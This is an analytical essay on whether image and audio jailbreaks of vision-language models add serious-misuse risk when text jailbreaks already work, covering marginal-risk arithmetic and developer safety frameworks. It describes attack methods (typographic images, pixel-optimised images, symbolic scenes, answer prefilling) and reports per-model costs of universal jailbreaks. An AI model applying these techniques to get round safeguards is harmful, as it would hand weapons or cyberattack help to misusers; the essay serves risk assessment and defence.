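# Whether multimodal jailbreaks add misuse risk when text-only jailbreaks already succeed

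## What multimodal jailbreaks are and why they may be redundant

A jailbreak is an input built to make an AI model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A text jailbreak uses only text. Many current models also accept images or audio, and in a multimodal jailbreak, an image or audio input helps get past the safeguards. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2023, mostly against vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

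Multimodal jailbreaks may work without making anyone more dangerous, because a person whose request a model refuses can also try a text jailbreak, switch to a model without safeguards, or search the web. If those alternatives give the same help, blocking image jailbreaks prevents little harm.

The question matters for serious misuse, meaning help with weapons, cyberattacks and comparable crimes. Some early work measured milder harm. For example, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported the share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute, but a model that produces insults is embarrassing rather than dangerous. The stakes are much higher for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on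 many hardened targets without human direction.

### How an image reaches the language model

A language model computes on numbers, so software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes the usual VLM design, in which a vision encoder converts a picture into embeddings and a connector projects them into the space that the language model uses for text. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025), the system then joins both sets of embeddings into a single matrix, with one row for each token from the picture or the prompt, and the language model generates its answer from the whole matrix much as it would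 from text.

No step in this chain has to turn the picture into written words. The model can therefore interpret a photographed sentence the same way as a typed one even though the two are encoded as quite different numbers, and the safety problem starts with that difference.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of scraped data, then put it through refusal training, which uses far fewer examples to teach it to decline harmful requests. As a result, the model can learn to understand some kind of input without having seen refusals for it. Peláez-González and colleagues call this gap "mismatched generalization". Adding images expands both sets of data, though probably not equally, because developers can scrape images in bulk but generally have to make refusal examples by hand.

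In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues call the same problem a cross-modality alignment gap. Their lay summary says that safety training "relies almost entirely on text examples", which probably overstates the case for some developers. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes training the company's first widely available image-reading model on harmful requests in which pictures replaced the most harmful phrases. The company's newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests of disallowed requests that combine text and images. The width of the gap depends on how much of this work a developer does.

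Refusal training also leaves gaps in text. Peláez-González and colleagues group requests in rarely used languages and requests in simple ciphers with text inside images. On their account, an image is one more way to make a request in a form that refusal training missed, and an attacker who cannot use images may find another.

### Typographic, optimised and suggestive images

The simplest attack is typographic. It puts the harmful request in an image as written words and pairs it with a harmless-looking text prompt that directs the model to the image. FigStep, which later papers often use as a baseline, works this way, and other versions distort or encode the writing. OpenAI tested the idea in 2023 by turning a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. One of its countermeasures was to extract text from incoming images with character-recognition software and compute moderation scores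 for it. Typographic attacks seem to be becoming less effective against the leading models, according to evaluations that Azulay and colleagues cite.

An optimised image is one whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted until the model complies. The process resembles training, in which an algorithm works out how a small change to each of the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Here the algorithm leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to bring the model's output closer to the compliant answer the attacker wants. Attackers commonly limit how much the pixels may change so that people notice nothing odd. The method suits pixels because their values vary almost continuously, but it doesn't suit words because there is nothing in between one word and the next.

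Calculating those adjustments directly requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights. Users of a commercial chatbot can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access), so they must build the image against another model and rely on transfer, the success of an attack on a model it wasn't built against. Reports on transfer conflict. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) claims notable transfer to several open models, while *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* describes it as "extremely difficult to obtain". The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) falls between white-box and black-box because it needed only the vision encoder, not the language model behind it.

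An attacker who has a model's weights (white-box access) can remove its safeguards directly, and so has little use for an image optimised to bypass them. For serious misuse, optimised images therefore matter mainly if they transfer to a more capable model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

Other images imply the request through symbols or context. Azulay and colleagues built four versions:

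- a message in invented symbols, with a key
- a scene in which a harmless object stands where a dangerous one belongs
- a familiar kind of cover or poster with the telling word swapped out
- a visual analogy whose solution is the forbidden concept

In each case, neither the prompt nor the picture states the harmful request explicitly, so the model has to infer it. None of the four needs white-box access. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* by using ordinary, unaltered photographs. Their automated system looks for something in the scene that it can connect to a harmful conversation.

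Real attacks mix these principles. Some scatter parts of the request across a crowded collage, on the theory that visual clutter distracts the model's safety processing. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that each published attack changes several properties of the image at once, so comparing their success rates cannot show which property made an attack succeed.

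Audio attacks follow the same principles as image attacks. An attacker delivers the harmful request as sound instead of text, sometimes after simple alterations like those tested in *Beyond Text* (2025). Sound is also a continuous signal, so an algorithm can in principle adjust a recording as it adjusts pixels.

### The layers an attack has to pass

In a commercial product, a jailbreak has to get past other safeguards as well as the model's own refusals. For Astra, OpenAI lists refusal training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption". A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Account monitoring covers users rather than single requests. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and has widened the context it monitors for them.

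An image helps more against some of these safeguards than others. It may get past refusal training for the reasons above. It can also defeat an input classifier that handles only text, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that moving a jailbreak's reasoning into an image makes text-based searches for jailbreaks infeasible. But the answer is still text. Azulay and colleagues found that standard text classifiers could flag compliant answers even where the attack had got past image filters. A classifier that checks the answer, or a monitor that follows an account over weeks, has much the same evidence whether the request came as an image or as text.

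Most of the evidence on jailbreaks concerns the model's own refusals. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its GPT-6 Astra card without its production safeguards, and notes that the tests measure only one layer of protection. A high success rate in such a test shows that refusal training failed, but not that a customer using the finished product would have got the answer.

### What a success rate measures

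The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers when the attack is used. Papers differ in what they count as an answer and how many tries they allow.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues have a judge model record whether the tested model refused and rate the answer from 1 to 5 on each of two scales, for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

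(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2,

where refusal is 1 or 0. They rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and count 0.5 or more as a success. Azulay and colleagues allow five attempts and require at least one answer that a panel of three judge models rates as fully compliant. Chen, Wang and colleagues allow up to 20 rounds of conversation, and count the share of images that led to at least one unsafe answer.

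The number of tries alone can change an attack success rate (ASR). If an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, at least one of five tries succeeds in about 41% of cases, and at least one of 20 in about 88%. Comparing ASRs from different papers is therefore not very informative.

The comparison condition matters just as much. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues and *Beyond Text* both compare image attacks with the plain harmful request in text. That is a sensible way to test whether the image has any effect, but it is the wrong baseline for judging redundancy, because a determined person whose plain request is refused will try a text jailbreak next.

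ASR also averages over requests, while someone with a serious project needs answers to a series of them. That need explains the interest in a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests to a given system. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) defines the image version as a single picture that can compel answers to a wide range of harmful queries, and notes that few methods aim for this. Universality is different from transfer, which means that an attack works on many systems, and an attack can have either property without the other.

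### The argument and the replies to it

Nobody appears to have published the redundancy argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that do appear in print.

1. A multimodal jailbreak unlocks help that the model could already give. It does not make the model more capable.
2. A person who wants that help for serious misuse has other routes to it: a text jailbreak, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, so that its user can remove its safeguards), or web search.
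3. At least one of those routes gives equally good help and costs that person no more in money, skill and risk of detection.
4. The added risk of a route is the harm that it makes possible beyond what all other available routes already allow.

Conclusion: multimodal jailbreaks add little risk of serious misuse.

The redundancy argument applies only when the user is the attacker, which *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) treats as the defining feature of jailbreaking. Images planted to hijack someone else's AI agent need separate analysis.

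A footnote in OpenAI's GPT-4V system card comes closest to endorsing premise 1. It says the testers did not focus on areas such as weapons development because "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". That judgement was about one model in 2023, and it concerned what the model could do, not how easily someone could get past its refusals. But the same card calls image input a new vector for jailbreaks.

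The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that automated text attacks were too weak to break aligned models reliably and that image attacks were easy, but conjectured that better text attacks might gain the same control. Qi and colleagues conceded something similar about their own results. Both were discussing automated search, but a misuser can just as well copy a jailbreak that someone wrote by hand. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues report that text attacks tend to become less effective on VLMs as multimodal safety training improves, which would weaken premise 2 over time.

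Premise 4 is a choice about how to measure risk. Its drawback is that when two equally effective routes are open, each has an added risk near zero, even if closing both would prevent a good deal of harm.

Several papers reject, or come close to rejecting, the conclusion that multimodal jailbreaks are redundant. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* concludes that multimodal models are easier to jailbreak than text-only ones. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) calls adversarial images a "complementary evasion channel" and holds that text and images work best together. However, its text-only condition used prompts from the same attack system, whereas an attacker could pick the best text jailbreak in circulation.

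Three more specific replies run through this literature:

- **Cheaper.** Image attacks may take less effort, because an algorithm can adjust pixels more easily than words, as Qi and colleagues suggest, and because image-only attacks needed fewer queries than text-only ones in *IDEATOR* (2024), although they were generally less effective.
- **More universal.** A single optimised image may work for many different requests, including ones that played no part in building it, as *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* claims for its method.
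- **Harder to patch.** Filters and refusal training made for text may miss what a picture conveys, so image attacks could go on working after developers have closed the text route.

If multimodal jailbreaks took fewer resources or were more universal than text-only ones, that would count against premise 3. If they remained hard to patch, that would instead gradually weaken premise 2, at least for closed models whose help no open-weight model or search engine can match.

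## How to calculate the risk that another input channel adds

Premise 4 of the redundancy argument rests on added risk. To put a number on it, take a set of harmful requests that an attacker might make and draw one at random. The added risk of image input is

P(text, image or another route works) − P(text or another route works).

The risk that image input adds is the share of requests for which an image jailbreak gets the attacker usable help and every other route fails. The other routes include text-only jailbreaks, open-weight models and web search. Adding another route to the comparison can only reduce this share or leave it unchanged.

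### What two success rates can establish

Papers usually report a separate attack success rate (ASR) for each attack, but calculating the added risk also requires the share of requests on which both attacks work. Suppose text and image jailbreaks are the only routes to misuse, and that text jailbreaks work on a share t of requests, image jailbreaks on a share m, and both on a share b. At least one works on t + m − b, because t + m counts the overlap twice. Subtracting t, the share that text jailbreaks already reach, leaves an added risk of m − b.

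The overlap b can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. Nor can it be smaller than t + m − 1 where that number is positive, because two groups of requests that add up to more than the whole set must share some members. Putting these extremes into m − b gives the bounds:

max(0, m − t) ≤ added risk ≤ min(m, 1 − t).

In an invented example, text jailbreaks succeed on 80 of 100 requests and image jailbreaks succeed on 50. If all 50 are among the 80, images add nothing. If the 50 include all 20 requests that text failed on, images raise the combined success rate by 20 percentage points. If the two kinds of success are independent, images succeed on half of the remaining 20 and add 10 points. The general formula for the independent case is m(1 − t), where m is the image success rate and t is the text success rate.

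Assuming that text and image attacks succeed independently probably overstates how much the image attack adds. Both attacks target the same model, and if it refuses some topics more firmly than others, they will tend to fail on the same requests. An attacker who saves images for the requests where text failed could succeed more often than independence predicts, but only if images work especially well on those requests.

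The same arithmetic for other invented rates gives very different answers:

| Text ASR | Image ASR | Least added | Added if independent | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0 points | 4.5 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 50% | 0 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 60% | 10% | 0 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points | 40 points | 50 points |

The risk that an image attack adds depends on how many requests it unlocks that text attacks don't, so its attack success rate (ASR) alone can't measure that risk. An image attack that works 90% of the time can add less than one that works 10% of the time if text attacks already unlock the same requests. If the image ASR is higher than the text ASR on the same set of requests, the image attack must have unlocked some that text didn't. Otherwise, a researcher has to compare the results of both attacks on each request and count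 the requests that only the image attack unlocked.

A real attacker isn't limited to one text jailbreak, so t should cover every text jailbreak the attacker could use. If three text jailbreaks each unlock half the requests, independently of one another, together they unlock 87.5%, and images can add at most 12.5 percentage points. The number of tries should also be the same with and without images. If a test compares five text tries with five text tries plus five image tries, five more text tries could have produced the same gain as the images.

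The success rate per request is only an indirect measure of harm. If a project needs ten answers and the requests succeed or fail independently, an attacker with an 80% success rate per request gets all ten in about 11% of cases, and one with a 90% rate does so in about 35%. A gain of 10 percentage points per request thus becomes a gain of 24 points per project. But if no serious project needs the answers that only image jailbreaks can get, the gain per project is zero. A full estimate would weight each request by how much harm its answer enables and how many people would ask for it.

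### What the attacker has to pay

Success rates also don't measure how much money, time or skill each success took. An attacker with more of these can often turn a failure into a success, so the resources needed to get help may be a better measure than the chance of getting it.

Someone who wants a particular kind of help will normally take the easiest route to it, where difficulty includes money, working hours, skill and the risk of getting caught. If the easiest existing route has difficulty c and an image attack has difficulty i, the attacker faces the smaller of the two. A new route matters only if it is easier than all the others.

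In a hypothetical example, getting harmful help from a weakly defended model costs $50. Getting the same help from a strongly defended model costs $10,000 with a text jailbreak and $500 with an image jailbreak.

If the two models are equally capable, the attacker pays $50 with or without the image attack, so the image attack adds no risk even though it cuts the price of breaking the strong model by 95%, from $10,000 to $500. If only the strong model can do the harm, the $50 option doesn't help the attacker, and the image attack adds risk from everyone who can spend $500 but not $10,000. Suppose that out of 1,000 would-be attackers, 300 can spend at least $500 and 20 of them can spend $10,000. The image attack then makes the harm affordable for another 280 people. It makes almost no difference to a state weapons programme, which could have paid either price.

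Many real cases will fall in between. If a plot succeeds 2% of the time with the weak model's help and 10% of the time with the strong model's, the $50 route only partly replaces the $500 one.

The rule that attackers take the cheapest route also assumes that they know their options and can switch between them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined a closely related claim for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research nonprofit. The claim is that a developer can relax its safeguards without raising total risk once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, they list three conditions that would have to hold:

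- **Awareness.** Bad actors know about the risky model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable.
- **Low switching costs.** Bad actors can move to it with little friction. This is also questionable in their view, and moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively expensive.
- **No complementarities.** Using two risky models together gives no extra benefit. They think this unlikely to hold.

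All three affect the comparison of invented prices. If running the $50 model takes another $500 worth of hardware and effort, its real price is $550 and the $500 image attack is cheaper. Complementary models are a bigger problem for the calculation, because an attacker who benefits from using both will want both routes rather than just the cheaper one. Awareness seems less of a problem, because anybody who can find and use a published image jailbreak has probably heard of open-weight models.

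### One system or all systems

Whether the $500 image attack seemed important or pointless depended on which alternatives counted. A one-system baseline includes only the other ways to get help from the same AI system, so the image attack cuts the price from $10,000 to $500 regardless of what the weak $50 model can do. An all-systems baseline includes every way to get the same help, so it also counts the $50 model if that model is capable enough.

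A developer can use the one-system baseline to learn whether fixing its image safeguards would make its own product harder to misuse, and the all-systems baseline to learn whether the fix would prevent harm in the world. If an image attack adds no risk on the one-system baseline, it adds none on the all-systems baseline either, because extra alternatives can't raise the added risk. But an attack that adds no risk on the all-systems baseline may still add some on the one-system baseline.

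OpenAI has used something close to an all-systems baseline for a whole model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave extra weight to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. It compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning of the rival open-weight models it tested (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though a determined attacker might do some. The comparison may therefore have understated what people could already get, and so overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

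### What happens when developers harden text first

The risk that images add can rise even when image attacks stay the same. In the earlier example, text works on 80% of requests, images work on 50%, and successes are independent, so images add 10 percentage points. If the developer improves its text defences but not its image defences, and text jailbreaks then work on only 20% of requests, images add 40 points, or 30 if the successes overlap as much as possible.

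Total risk has still fallen, since the share of requests on which at least one route works has dropped from 90% to 60%. But if the image route had been closed throughout, the same improvement in text defences would have cut that share from 80% to 20%. The open image channel has therefore halved the benefit of the developer's work on text.

Suppose a text jailbreak of the strong model costs $300 and an image attack costs $500, so images are redundant. If the developer then raises the cost of a text jailbreak to $10,000, the attacker switches to images and pays $500, so the attacker's cost rises by $200 rather than $9,700. A developer deciding whether image defences are worth the effort should therefore estimate the risk that images will add after the next round of work on text defences.

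The drawback of premise 4 applies here too. If text jailbreaks and image jailbreaks each unlock the same 80% of requests, blocking only one kind doesn't reduce the risk, but blocking both reduces it by 80 percentage points. A developer therefore also needs to calculate the effect of blocking both.

Against the all-systems baseline, progress in other models reduces the added risk. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, both text and image jailbreaks of the closed model add less risk.

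### The marginal-risk framework

Policy researchers usually call added risk marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea for the dispute about open-weight models. They define it there as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

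1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models raise the risk beyond that level.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models had raised the risk.

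"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" works through two threats and reaches different conclusions about them. It rates the marginal risk of open models as low for finding security holes in software automatically, partly because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. (That was in early 2024, well before OpenAI reported what Astra can do.) It rates the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, so an alternative existed here too, but an open model tuned for the purpose takes far less skill to use once somebody shares it.

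The framework carries over to image jailbreaks with few changes. Existing risk (step 2) is the misuse that text jailbreaks, open-weight models and search already allow, so a study that compares an image attack only with a plain typed request skips this step. Existing defences (step 3) include classifiers that check a model's answers however the request arrived. Step 5 covers the effect of hardening one channel first, because Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to anticipate how defences will change.

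Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed that the risks of greater openness should be judged in this way, by comparison with existing alternatives. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with those alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much extra risk open-weight models pose relative to closed ones.

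### Does a worsening baseline excuse everything?

Comparing every new risk with existing ones is dangerous because each model on the market becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the baseline keeps rising. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% in a month. The total rises by 10%, though every company can describe its own share as small. A company can also keep each increase small by releasing its improvements in smaller steps. The post compares this with a laboratory whose poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless.

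Williams and colleagues raise much the same worry more formally. They describe a "race to the bottom", in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, and a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases accumulate unnoticed. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* links the problem to the choice of baseline. With a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, does not change as new models are released.

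Jailbreaks can produce the same pattern inside one company. The image and text teams can each cite the jailbreaks that still work in the other's channel, so neither has a reason to fix its own channel first.

A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that the marginal risk from one developer can be small when several developers could each cause the harm. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first such system does so. Two developers give an 86.4% chance of disaster and three give 89.28%, so the third adds less than three points. The author accepted the point and added a correction to the post. The example also supports the critic, because an 86.4% chance of disaster is intolerable whatever the third developer does. The commenter agreed that such calculations ignore the possibility of coordination.

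A better reply is that added risk and total risk measure different things. If a text jailbreak gives the same help for the same effort, closing the image route alone will prevent little harm, and a developer that believes otherwise will waste its time. That doesn't make the total risk acceptable or justify leaving both routes open. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a small added risk as permission, but not against using added risk to decide which repairs would help, provided that someone also tracks the total against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable.

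### How developers' own frameworks treat it

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025, and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between static historical standards and marginal assessments, and several developers use both.

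| Developer and document | What it compares a model with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | A rival's high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for known biological and chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026), for novel biological and chemical weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | No |
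| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), for security levels | Publicly available models with weaker security | Yes |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | A world without this particular model | Yes |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Apparently |

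In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI attached conditions to its moving baseline. It promised to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition would limit how far companies could lower their safeguards in response to each other, but it wouldn't stop them from starting. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can do the checking well, because it often can't see what safeguards a competitor has. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising its *Preparedness Framework*, so the clause may not survive in this form.

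Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that earlier versions committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. But the May 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues quote, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, because it believes the risk to society depends on all developers together. The newer policy also requires regular reports that assess the overall level of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi interprets one aim of these reports as candour about models that pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk. That would partly answer the objection about worsening baselines.

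A weakness of Meta's test is that it assesses each route separately. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If the test is read literally, two equally dangerous models could each stay below the threshold because the other exists.

The entries in the table compare a model with other models or tools, not one input channel with another, but the choice of baseline still affects the redundancy argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the 2021 baseline to decide how dangerous a model's capabilities are, not whether a given jailbreak matters. If OpenAI judged jailbreaks by the same baseline, it would not count a text jailbreak of a current model or a current open-weight model as an existing alternative. It would therefore treat all the risk from an image attack as added risk, even if either of those already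 provided the same help.

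## How easily text jailbreaks get past current safeguards

The closest of premise 2's alternatives to an image jailbreak is a text jailbreak of the same model. How easy a text jailbreak is depends heavily on who built the model, what the request is about and how skilled the attacker is.

### What expert attackers achieve

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023. Some of its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

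Jailbreaking with text has become much harder on some systems. AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the second, experts spent over seven hours and had to invent a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The two attacks worked about equally well.

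AISI credits the improvement to companies' targeted work on safeguards: better refusal training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Greater general capability seems to have contributed little. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A more capable model may therefore be just as easy to jailbreak with text if its developer hasn't built better defences.

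The strength of safeguards also varies by type of request and by model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies described a model that his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies called time a rough measure, and it does depend on the attackers' prior knowledge and luck.

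Much of this unevenness is deliberate. A developer may build a safeguard classifier for one subject, such as biological weapons, and rely on refusal training alone for others. AISI also found gaps within protected subjects, where models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Image generation seems to be one of the less protected areas. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard got such images from both ChatGPT and Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them.

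### What a fixed list of cheap attacks achieves

Few would-be criminals have AISI's expertise. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, measured what someone could do with a stock of known techniques and no adaptation to the target. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 that carry the harmful request, for instance as the missing part of a fictional document
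- 21 that make compliance more likely, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 that change the form of the content, for instance by encoding the text
- 6 scripted follow-up messages

Each attack starts with one of the 23 and can add several of the 21, plus one change of form and one follow-up. This allows more than 100 million combinations, of which the researchers tested 1,500. A program put together 1,000 of those at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose the other 500.

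The researchers tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests ask for technical details that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half make the harmful purpose obvious. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained at least half the harmful details on a prepared list. The researchers ran an attack on all 72 requests in a domain only after it passed two smaller trials, and they called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

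Two of the four newest models were vulnerable to universal attacks. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal in at least one domain, although the expert hadn't designed them for any particular model. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. None of the attacks were universal in any domain on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

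FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find by searching for about fifteen minutes. Its headline prices for a universal jailbreak are $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 in the cyber domain alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, it estimates that an attacker using this method would need to spend more than $14,000, if a universal jailbreak exists at all.

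The low prices are averages, obtained by dividing what the random search cost by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and needs to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. This estimate makes an allowance for near-duplicates and gives higher prices:

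| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

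Even the higher prices are trivial for anyone planning a serious crime. But they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so the ratio between two models' prices is more informative than either price.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, and the researchers used this kind of assumption to estimate the cost of the search. The limit applies to someone who picks attacks at random from the same set. A skilled person who learns from each refusal might pay much less.

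### How far to trust the leaderboard

The biology column is surprising because the search found no universal jailbreak there, even on the two weak models. The developers may have defended biology best, as AISI's results suggest. However, FAR.AI's announcement describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain, which seems to conflict with the biology result.

Grading errors may also partly explain the zeros in biology. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of the successes of every biological attack, a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. They probably miss fewer when an attack works very well, since the expert's attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still,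 the missed jailbreaks make the biology result weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Grading errors are less likely to explain the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The hand-labelled answers included 200 chosen at random from attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After reviewing the disputed cases a second time, the staff found no real jailbreaks among these 200.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results shouldn't be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is partly right, since Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a criminal. But they counted a jailbreak as successful only if it produced specific, actionable content on most of a domain's requests, so the successes involved more than a few embarrassing remarks.

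Some of the 1,500 attacks used images, since the 17 changes of form include turning text into a typographic image. Timm and colleagues describe no audio technique. An attack could use only one of the 17 changes, and several of them are text encodings, so images probably appeared in a small minority of the random attacks. The published totals don't separate attacks with images from text-only attacks, so the leaderboard can't give an exact success rate for text alone, but it seems unlikely that hundreds of successes all depended on an image.

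FAR.AI's tests of two Chinese models are clearer evidence that text jailbreaks easily get past safeguards. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depending on the domain. A public jailbreak written for that model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

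### Sustained attacks on the best defences

Anthropic's models resist text jailbreaks partly because the company uses Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

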